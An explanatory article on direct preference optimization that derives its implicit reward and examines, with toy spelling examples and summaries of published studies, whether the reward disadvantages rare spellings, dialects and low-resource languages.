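# Do the implicit rewards of direct preference optimization disadvantage rare spellings, dialects and languages?

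## What is the implicit reward, and what could "biased" mean here?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on prompts with two answers each, one of which a person (or another model) preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO skips the separate model but still defines an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the trained model is to produce an answer than the starting model was.

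The implicit reward is calculated entirely from probabilities, and language models tend to give low probabilities to unusual spellings, dialect writing and languages with little training text. The reward may therefore disadvantage such text. Whether it does depends on how the reward is defined and on what "disadvantage" means, which is less clear than it sounds.

### Tokens, probabilities and two models

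Language models process text as tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and range from a single byte to a whole word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, and its vocabulary depends on the text it was trained on. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe a tokenizer with 196,608 tokens in *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese models. They trained it on a mixture of roughly 68% English and code, 18% Japanese, 9% Chinese and 5% Korean, and added 256 single-byte tokens so that it can encode any string. A tokenizer like this usually gives a common word one token but may split a rare spelling into several, which raises the text's fertility, the average number of tokens per word. For example, it might keep "tonight" whole but split "tonite" into "ton" and "ite".

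Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token of the answer, then to every possible second token given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Here π is the policy, the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so an extra token can never raise the total.

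Perplexity removes this dependence on length by averaging. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 have a joint probability of 1/64 and a perplexity of about 2.8, the same as if the model had picked among about 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. High perplexity means the model assigns the text a low probability for its length.

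DPO involves two models. The policy π has weights that change during training, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO began. That copy has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers.

### From preferences to a reward

The derivation has two ingredients. The first is a model of how people choose, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden numerical reward r(x,y), and that the probability of someone preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

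P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probability that one response is preferred over the other depends only on the margin, the difference between their rewards, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

The second ingredient is an objective for the policy. Maximizing a learned reward outright is risky, because the policy can drift into text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the objective charges for departures from the reference model:

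maximize E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over answers that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those answers. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarization task.

This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines. Since both terms are averages over the same answers, the objective is the average of

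r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β.

Now r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ].

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over answers. It is positive everywhere, but its values do not add up to one. Their total is

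Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

which goes by the name of the partition function. Dividing the denominator by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π_r, and what remains to minimize is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not involve π at all. The first is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π_r itself:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

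In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale.

As a recipe this is hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets around the difficulty by running the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers to one prompt. The term β log Z(x) enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out. Everything left over is a probability that the two models can compute, and DPO trains π by minimizing, over the preference data,

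−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.002, then at β = 0.1 its implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. (Some later methods drop π_ref and use the policy's likelihood alone. That is a reference-free reward, and it is a different quantity.)

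The implicit reward is a sum of one log-ratio per token, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reach the same sum in *From r to Q* by rederiving DPO token by token.

This algebra is not in dispute. Even *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), which is sharply critical of DPO, starts from the same equations. It proves that when losses of DPO's type improve the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, they also make it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal.

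### Why rewards for different prompts do not compare

The cancellation works only if both answers follow the same prompt. A toy example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let β = 1, and suppose there are two prompts, A and B, each with two possible answers to which the reference model gives probability 1/2. The true rewards are 1 and 0 for the answers to A, and 3 and 3 for the answers to B.

With prompt A, Z is (e + 1)/2, or about 1.86. The best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. The difference is exactly 1, the same as between their true rewards. With prompt B, the two answers have equal true rewards, so the best policy stays at 1/2 each and both implicit rewards are 0. An answer with a true reward of 3 therefore has a lower implicit reward than an answer with a true reward of 1. The margins within each prompt are right,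 but the order across prompts is reversed because the implicit reward measures an answer against what the reference model would have produced for that prompt.

Any reward model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt has this looseness. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Same-prompt comparisons therefore can't determine that function, so DPO settles it by convention. In each family of equivalent rewards, exactly one has the form β log[π/π_ref] for a policy π whose probabilities sum to one, and DPO uses that one.

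A question in Swahili and its English translation are different prompts, as are a question in standard spelling and the same question in dialect spelling. If the average implicit reward is lower for the Swahili exchanges, log Z(x) could account for the entire difference, so the lower average would not be evidence of a disadvantage. A sound comparison either holds the prompt fixed and varies only the answer, or compares margins, in which Z cancels.

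### The explicit alternative

Explicit reward models are the separate scorers that DPO made unnecessary, and they resemble implicit ones more closely than the names suggest. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define the two side by side. Both start from the same language model. For the explicit version, developers run the prompt and answer through the network and take the hidden representation at the end, a long list of numbers h(x,y) that the network would normally use to predict the next token. They then add an output layer, a "linear head", which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

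r(x,y) = ⟨u, h(x,y)⟩

where u is the list of weights. The preference data can be identical to DPO's, and so is the loss, −log σ of the margin. The one difference lies in how the score comes out of the network. An explicit reward model computes it from a single vector, whereas an implicit reward adds up log-ratios for the particular tokens that happen to make up the answer.

### Where implicit rewards are in use

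Implicit rewards are used in DPO's training loss, which is a function of their margin, and also to score answers and select training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, took models already trained with DPO and sampled several new answers per prompt. They labeled the answer with the highest implicit reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then ran DPO again on these pairs. With a length penalty and some of the original preference data mixed back in, this raised two models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat answers, by 8.02 and 9.35 points. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the margin to choose which existing pairs to train on. For personalized writing, where ranked pairs are scarce, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized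 Preference Optimization* (2026) describes implicit rewards as the usual means of building them. A bias in the implicit reward matters more when the reward is used as a scorer, because the bias passes into the labels and from there into the next model.

Researchers also benchmark DPO-trained models as reward models, alongside explicit reward models. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward.

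DPO has become less common in frontier post-training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the open recipe of 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with large-scale reinforcement learning at the center from 2025 on. In the accompanying conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says basically everyone except the Olmo 3 team has since dropped DPO from the leading recipes and moved preferences into the reward of the reinforcement learning stage.

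DPO is still common outside frontier models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from each of the three stages for its fully open reasoning models. Liu and colleagues finished both LLM-jp-4 models with SFT and DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026) applies 140 DPO updates of 128 pairs each to a small model, averaging the implicit reward over the answer's tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a DPO variant, Anchored Preference Optimization.

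Others use an online form of DPO, in which the policy generates new answers during training and a separate reward model compares them to produce the preference labels. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of open-weight models from the French company Mistral, and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) both describe this method. The loss still depends on the policy's implicit rewards, so a disadvantage for some kind of text could come from those rewards or from the separate model's labels.

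### Three things "disadvantage" can mean

Suppose someone asks when the library closes. "It closes at nine tonight" and "It closes at nine tonite" give the same correct answer.

Score bias means that, for the same prompt, one form of writing gets a lower reward than another with the same content. For example, an answer might have a reward of 0.4 with "tonight" and 0.1 with "tonite". The difference counts as score bias whether or not it was learned from people who marked down "tonite" when they labeled the data.

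Measuring an accuracy gap also requires a wrong answer, such as "It closes at six tonight." Suppose that, on a hundred questions like this, a reward model ranks the right answer above the wrong one 95 times when both contain "tonight", but only 80 times when both contain "tonite". Its accuracy gap is 15 percentage points.

Generation bias concerns what the trained model writes. A model that answers the library question a thousand times and writes "tonight" in 990 answers and "tonite" in ten has a generation bias, assuming the two spellings are equally good.

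Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A scorer that subtracts 0.3 from every answer containing "tonite" has a score bias on every question but no accuracy gap, since the right and wrong answers lose the same amount. A scorer whose rewards for the two spellings are equal on average but much noisier for "tonite" has an accuracy gap but no score bias on average.

Generation comes apart from reward in another way. Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward gives

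log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + (implicit reward)/β,

so what the policy writes depends on where the reference model started as well as on the reward. If the reference model writes "tonight" 99 times for each "tonite", and DPO leaves both probabilities as they were, the two answers have equal implicit rewards and the policy goes on writing 99 to 1. DPO could even multiply the probability of "tonite" by ten, which is a large positive reward, and "tonite" would remain the rarer spelling by a wide margin. A chatbot that hardly ever writes in dialect is therefore weak evidence about its implicit reward.

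Razin and colleagues showed that a model's implicit reward can rank answers accurately even when the model never generates a correct one. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to find Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Each training pair contained one valid and one invalid route. The model's implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the 98.0% of an explicit reward model, but the model generated no valid routes when asked to produce them. According to their theory, the implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β), so a probability that starts tiny often stays tiny. Spelling is much easier than this task, but the argument does not depend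 on the task, so a policy could rank dialect answers almost perfectly and practically never write one.

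## Does text that the reference model finds unlikely get a lower reward?

Low probability under the reference model doesn't by itself lower an answer's implicit reward, because the reward formula divides by that probability. This follows exactly from the algebra at the start of training and at the ideal optimum. But the reference model's probabilities still influence the policy, so they affect what the trained model writes. They also affect the score when someone computes it without the reference model.

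### At the start, every reward is zero

DPO starts the policy as a copy of the reference model. Until the first update, π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are equal for every answer, so their ratio is 1 and the implicit reward is β log 1 = 0.

Suppose the reference model gives "It closes at nine tonight" a probability of 0.09 and "It closes at nine tonite" a probability of 0.01. Both have a reward of zero at the start of training, because the reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, and the two are still equal. The same is true of an answer in a language that barely appeared in the training text, even if its probability is e⁻⁴⁰⁰.

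The margin is therefore zero on every training pair, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Rafailov and colleagues differentiate the loss and find that it weights each pair by σ(reward of the rejected answer − reward of the preferred answer). At the start this is 1/2 for every pair, whether the answers are in dialect or in standard English. (Equal weights don't guarantee equal progress. The weight multiplies a gradient of log-probabilities, which can be larger for some texts than for others.)

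All this depends on dividing by the probability from the right reference model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that some developers of DPO models don't document which reference model they used. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing.

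The wrong reference could also produce a spurious score bias. Suppose a researcher divides by the pretrained model π_pre, when DPO actually started from the fine-tuned model π_SFT. The result is

β log[π/π_pre] = β log[π/π_SFT] + β log[π_SFT/π_pre].

The last term measures the effect of supervised fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning examples all used standard spelling, that term is probably lower for "tonite" than for "tonight", and the researcher would find a bias that DPO did not cause.

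### At the optimum, only the true reward is left

If DPO reaches its ideal optimum, an answer's implicit reward is r(x,y) − β log Z(x), which is its true reward minus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The answer's own reference probability does not appear in this formula.

If the two spellings should get the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. With a factor of 4, "tonight" goes from 0.09 to 0.36 and "tonite" from 0.01 to 0.04. At β = 0.1, both then have an implicit reward of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, even though "tonight" is still nine times as likely as "tonite".

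A low reference probability also doesn't limit which rewards DPO can represent. Every family of equivalent rewards includes one of the form β log[π/π_ref] for any reference model whose probabilities are all above zero. Language models meet this condition because they never assign exactly zero probability to a string of tokens from their vocabulary.

If raters marked down "tonite", its implicit reward is lower too. But this bias comes from the labels, and training an explicit reward model on the same labels would also encourage it.

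Real training uses a limited set of pairs and stops somewhere between these two points. Few of those pairs are likely to differ only in spelling. Where none do, the margin between "tonight" and "tonite" depends on how the policy generalizes from other pairs. So the algebra rules out low reference likelihood alone as a cause of score bias, but trained models could still have that bias.

### The policy keeps the reference model's odds

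The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Dividing this expression for one answer a by the same expression for another answer b gives

π(a|x)/π(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)] × exp( (r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β ).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the reference model's odds stay the same after training, whatever the value of β. For example, if the reference model gives "tonight" a probability of 0.09 and "tonite" 0.01, the odds are 9 to 1 both before and after training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum and describes it as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward.

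The two spellings become equally common when the reward gap in favor of "tonite" is β log 9, which is about 0.22 at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to about 55% of raters choosing "tonite". *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule in terms of raters. If a share α of them prefers the first answer, the policy's odds of giving that answer rather than the second are the reference model's odds multiplied by (α/(1−α))^(1/β). The table below applies this formula to the two spellings at β = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

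| Raters who prefer "tonite" | Odds of "tonight" to "tonite", β = 0.1 | Odds, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 519 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 50% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 55.5% | about 1 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 60% | 1 to 6.4 | 4 to 1 |
| 75% | 1 to 6,561 | 1 to 1 |

For a single word, then, the reference model's odds have fairly little influence at β = 0.1. If raters mildly prefer the rare spelling, training can reverse those odds, and if they prefer the common one just as mildly, it can nearly eliminate the rare spelling.

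Longer passages are different, because log-odds add up. Suppose an answer contains thirty dialect spellings and the reference model makes each of them nine times less likely than the standard form. The whole answer is then less likely by a factor of 9³⁰, and the reward gap needed to equalize the two versions is 30 × 0.22, or about 6.6. More than 99.8% of raters would have to prefer the dialect version. (This probably overstates the problem, since a model that has already produced several dialect words usually gives the next one a higher probability.)

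None of this is specific to DPO, because reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and the same KL penalty has the same optimum and therefore the same odds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still lead to different policies. Suppose "tonite" has a reward 0.11 higher than "tonight". At β = 0.1, the odds in favor of "tonight" fall from 9:1 to about 3:1, and doubling every reward would make them about even. If the two rewards are equal, doubling them doesn't change the odds.

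The KL penalty is meant to leave the model unchanged where the reward gives no reason to change it. If raters don't care about spelling, preserving the 9 to 1 odds can therefore be seen as the intended result rather than a bias. But those odds reflect the text the model was trained on, which may be a poor guide to what a particular user wants. A question written in dialect may already make a dialect answer more likely, but if raters are indifferent, preference training won't correct whatever imbalance is left. DPO inherits this generation bias, which can exist without any score bias.

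### Training can raise the margin without changing the ranking

So far the two answers have been equally good. The case is harder when the reference model gives a higher probability to the answer people rejected.

Log-probability differences are measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A difference of 1 nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7, and 50 nats is a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Suppose the rejected answer is 50 nats more likely than the preferred one under the reference model. The DPO margin is

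β × (log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)] + 50).

The policy ranks the preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one only if the first term in the parentheses reaches zero. At β = 0.1, that requires a margin of 5, which gives a loss of log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly once the margin is above zero, which corresponds to a loss below 0.693. When the loss is between 0.007 and 0.693, the reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

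The training signal for crossing this region also weakens as the margin grows, because the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5.

Chen and colleagues prove that this threshold holds for any gap c between the two reference log-probabilities. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at most −log σ(βc). They then measure the ranking accuracy of real models, which is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which compares the two answers' ratios of policy to reference probability.

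"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" found that most preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly in samples of 1,000 from common preference datasets. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, where several people had rated each pair, the open chat model Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% correctly. The paper calculated that a perfectly trained policy would rank 99% correctly, taking the median over values of β from 0.01 to 10. Length explains part of the shortfall, because preferred answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers the total probability. With log-probabilities averaged per token, Zephyr reached 54%, against 98% for a perfectly trained policy.

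Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, three times each, and tracked individual pairs during training. The loss fell steadily and the margins grew, but at the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the pairs ranked correctly at that point had been ranked correctly from the start. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well after the models had begun to overfit.

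The gaps in real data can be much larger than 50 nats. In one pair, the preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The short answer is 457.6 nats more likely under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin would have to exceed 45.76 before the preferred answer became more likely under the policy.

The losses on such pairs hint that unlikely answers do end up with lower rewards in practice. Chen and colleagues print three examples where the reference model made the rejected answer more than 400 nats likelier. Their losses at the best checkpoint, averaged over three training runs, are 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95. All are above the starting value of 0.693, so in at least some runs training had moved the implicit reward toward the rejected answer. Three examples at the opposite extreme, where the reference model made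 the preferred answer more than 500 nats likelier, have losses of 0.16, 0.052 and 0.003. But the six examples were chosen for illustration, and the preferred answers are much longer in the high-loss examples than in the low-loss ones, so length or ambiguous labels could account for the difference.

The main result concerns the policy's probabilities, so it is evidence about generation more than about score bias. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. As their Pythia model moved away from the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge preferred its answers) rose together at first, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Pushing a dialect answer's probability above that of its standard counterpart may therefore lower the quality of what the model writes.

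### Ignoring the reference model when it disagrees

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the fading weight "premature satisfaction". In its example, β is 1, and the rejected answer is 3 nats more likely than the chosen one under the reference model but only 1 nat more likely under the policy. The margin is therefore 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.119, although the policy still ranks the rejected answer higher.

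Even a better reference model often gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues measured the reference gap on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, using three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the version that had already been through preference training favored the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs.

Their remedy, HyPO, changes DPO only on these pairs, where it sets the reference gap to zero. The loss then depends on the policy's own ranking and keeps pushing until that ranking is right. In a matched comparison that started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, ranking accuracy reached 60.4%, against 55.9% for DPO, and a judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. (Yuan and colleagues also report a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO on chat benchmarks, but that version of HyPO includes a stronger reference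 model and an added target margin.)

HyPO modestly improves ranking accuracy but gives up the property that made DPO's optimum unbiased. Suppose raters split evenly between "tonight" and "tonite", so the training data contain equal numbers of pairs preferring each. DPO would leave the reference model's odds of 9 to 1 for "tonight" unchanged and the implicit rewards equal. HyPO keeps the reference gap of log 9 in pairs where raters preferred "tonight" and replaces it with zero where they preferred "tonite". If d is the policy's log-odds in favor of "tonight", the two kinds of pair balance when d − log 9 = −d, which gives d = ½ log 9, or odds of 3 to 1.

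So HyPO would make the rare spelling more common even though nobody asked for it. At β = 0.1, it would also give "tonite" an implicit reward about 0.11 higher than that of "tonight". This bias would apply equally to typos, though some people might welcome it as a correction. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that HyPO may amplify labeling errors when the reference model is right and the label is wrong.

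### Without the reference model, perplexity comes back

A reference-free reward skips the division and scores an answer by β log π(y|x). Its relation to the implicit reward is simple:

β log π(y|x) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log π_ref(y|x).

The extra term on the right is the reference model's log-likelihood, which DPO's reward removes. At β = 0.1, this term puts "tonite" 0.22 below "tonight" before training. If raters are indifferent between the spellings and DPO reaches its optimum, the gap is still 0.22 after training because the odds are still 9 to 1. Averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens removes the penalty for using more tokens, but the score then ranks answers purely by perplexity.

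This holds when someone scores text using only a DPO-trained model's likelihood. Training on a reference-free reward, as SimPO and several other methods do, is different because it can change the likelihoods that serve as scores. If the loss is −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)]) and raters split evenly between two spellings, the best policy makes them equally likely. Reference-free training could therefore remove an imbalance that DPO would preserve, but only if the data includes pairs that compare the two spellings. Without such pairs, nothing in the data directly offsets a rare spelling's low initial likelihood, which is now part of its score.

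Lambert and colleagues measured the accuracy of 14 DPO models on RewardBench with their reference models and again without them, using likelihood alone. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four categories (ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning).

Every model scored lower without its reference. The average score fell by between 4.5 and 18 points, with the largest drop for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from 82.2% to 64.2%. Safety scores fell most, by 9.8 to 48.7 points, and hard chat scores fell by 9.7 to 30.7. Length probably doesn't explain the overall drop, because a sum of log-probabilities favors short answers, and Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the better answer was about as long as the worse one or shorter.

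Three Qwen models went against the trend in ordinary chat and scored 25 to 36 points higher without a reference model. Qwen's developers didn't clearly document the reference model for their chat models, so the scores with a reference may have been computed with the wrong one.

Reasoning scores hardly fell, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 13.7. Many of the reasoning pairs contain two versions of a program that differ by only a token or two, one of them with a bug. A bug may well make code less likely, in which case likelihood is a reasonable guide to which version is correct. But the same sensitivity to likelihood would penalize a good answer written in a dialect spelling. RewardBench doesn't test that case directly, because its pairs differ in the quality of their content, not just in spelling.

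## How does preference training attach reward to particular wordings?

Since few training pairs differ only in spelling, the reward for an unusual spelling depends mostly on what the model learns from other answers. An explicit reward model generalizes through its hidden representation of the whole answer, which tends to reflect meaning. An implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens, so training can raise the reward for a standard spelling more than for a rare one, although in some experiments the opposite happened.

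### How one update changes the reward of an unseen answer

Razin, Lin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models and worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of a different answer. The pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The other answer, ȳ, responds to a prompt x̄ and isn't in the training data.

To keep the formulas manageable, they assume that training changes only the final layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. That layer is the list of weights u in an explicit reward model and the unembedding matrix in an implicit one. The unembedding matrix holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. The implicit model scores a possible next token by taking the inner product of the token's vector with the hidden representation of the text so far, the same multiply-and-add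 step that an explicit reward model performs with u. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

For an explicit reward model, the change in the unseen answer's reward is

Δr(x̄,ȳ) = ηg ⟨ h(x̄,ȳ), h(x,y⁺) − h(x,y⁻) ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and g is the pair's weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. The reward of ȳ rises if its representation is closer to that of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one. The wording of ȳ affects this change only through its representation, so the rewards of two answers with the same representation change by the same amount.

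For an implicit reward, the change is approximately

Δr(x̄,ȳ) ≈ ηgβ² [ Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁺) ⟨ h(x̄,ȳ<k), h(x,y⁺<l) ⟩ − Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁻) ⟨ h(x̄,ȳ<k), h(x,y⁻<l) ⟩ ]

Here k runs over the tokens of the unseen answer and l over the tokens of a training answer, while ȳ<k means all the tokens before the k-th. The formula pairs every token of the unseen answer with every token of the two training answers. Each inner product measures how similar the text before the two tokens is. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

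ρₖₗ(v) = 1[ȳₖ = vₗ] − π(ȳₖ | x, v<l) − π(vₗ | x̄, ȳ<k) + ⟨ π(· | x̄, ȳ<k), π(· | x, v<l) ⟩

where v is either y⁺ or y⁻. The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that the model would put the unseen answer's token in the training token's place, and the third is the reverse. The last term measures how far the model expects the same words in both places.

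If the tokens are identical, ρ is never negative, so a token that earned reward in one preferred answer tends to earn it again in similar contexts. If they differ, the first term is 0, and ρ is negative whenever the second and third terms add up to more than the last. This often happens when two words compete for the same place in a sentence, as two spellings of one word do. In that case, the more closely the context resembles that of the preferred answer, the more the preferred answer's part of the update lowers the unseen answer's reward. (If the model confidently expects some third word in both places, the last term is large and ρ can still be positive.)

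### A four-word example

Suppose someone asks when a concert is, and raters prefer "tonight" to "tomorrow". The only other possible answers are "tonite" and "tomoro". Each of the four words is a single token, and the two unusual spellings don't appear in the training data. The reference model makes each standard spelling nine times as likely as its variant.

All four answers follow the same prompt, so every inner product is the same positive number and the relative changes in reward depend only on ρ. For "tonite", ρ is −0.17 when paired with "tonight" and 0.01 when paired with "tomorrow". The first update therefore changes the reward of "tonite" in proportion to −0.17 − 0.01 = −0.18. The table gives this figure for each word, followed by the results of further training, which raises the score of "tonight" by log 4, lowers that of "tomorrow" by log 4 and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

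| Answer | Role in training | Reference probability | Relative change in first update | Probability after training | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tonight | Preferred | 0.54 | +0.82 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| tomorrow | Rejected | 0.36 | −1.18 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| tonite | Unseen | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| tomoro | Unseen | 0.04 | −0.18 | 0.02 | −0.09 |

After training, the reward of "tonite" is 0.14 lower than that of "tonight", a score bias that arose even though no rater compared the two spellings. The policy's generation bias has also grown, with the odds in favor of "tonight" rising from 9:1 to 36:1.

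"Tonite" still has a reward 0.14 higher than "tomorrow", the wrong answer used in training, but the same reward as "tomoro". The reward therefore distinguishes right from wrong in the standard spelling but not in the unusual one, which is an accuracy gap. "Tomoro" also has a higher reward than "tomorrow", so the unusual spelling helps a wrong answer. Training has left unusual spellings between the answers it pushed up and those it pushed down, rather than penalizing them in general.

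For comparison, suppose an explicit reward model represents each answer with just two numbers. The first is 1 for "tonight" or "tonite" and −1 for "tomorrow" or "tomoro", and the second is 1 for standard spelling and −1 for unusual spelling. If "tonight" is preferred to "tomorrow", the difference between their representations is (2, 0), and both spellings of "tonight" gain equally. But this equal gain depends on the data. If the rejected answer had been "tomoro", the difference would be (2, 2), and "tonite" would gain nothing, while "tonight" would gain reward for both its meaning and its spelling.

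### Why unseen tokens stay tied

Razin, Lin and colleagues prove a more general version of the tie between "tonite" and "tomoro". Their theorem assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, every training answer is one token long, both kinds of reward model can fit the training data perfectly, and the learning rate is sufficiently small. Under these conditions, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of one-token answers that never appeared in training is exactly 0.5 at every training step, however good the representations are.

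With one-token answers, the gradient changes a token's vector only if that token is an answer somewhere in the training data, so the vectors of unseen tokens never change. The margin between two unseen tokens depends only on how much their vectors have changed since training began, so it stays at zero, and a tie counts as half right.

The explicit reward model can rank new pairs more accurately. Its weights approach the direction that separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin, so it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. If the representations of "tonite" and "tonight" are close, those pairs will probably include "tonite" against "tomoro".

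The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Real training also changes the hidden representations, and a rare spelling may consist of smaller tokens that occur in other answers. The theorem also concerns new answers rather than new prompts. Razin, Lin and colleagues note that other work has shown implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts when the answers are the ones used in training.

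### An experiment with paraphrases

To test the prediction without fixing the representations, Razin, Lin and colleagues used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. They wrote four preferred answers expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained implicit and explicit reward models on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

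Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. When paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope" replaced those answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

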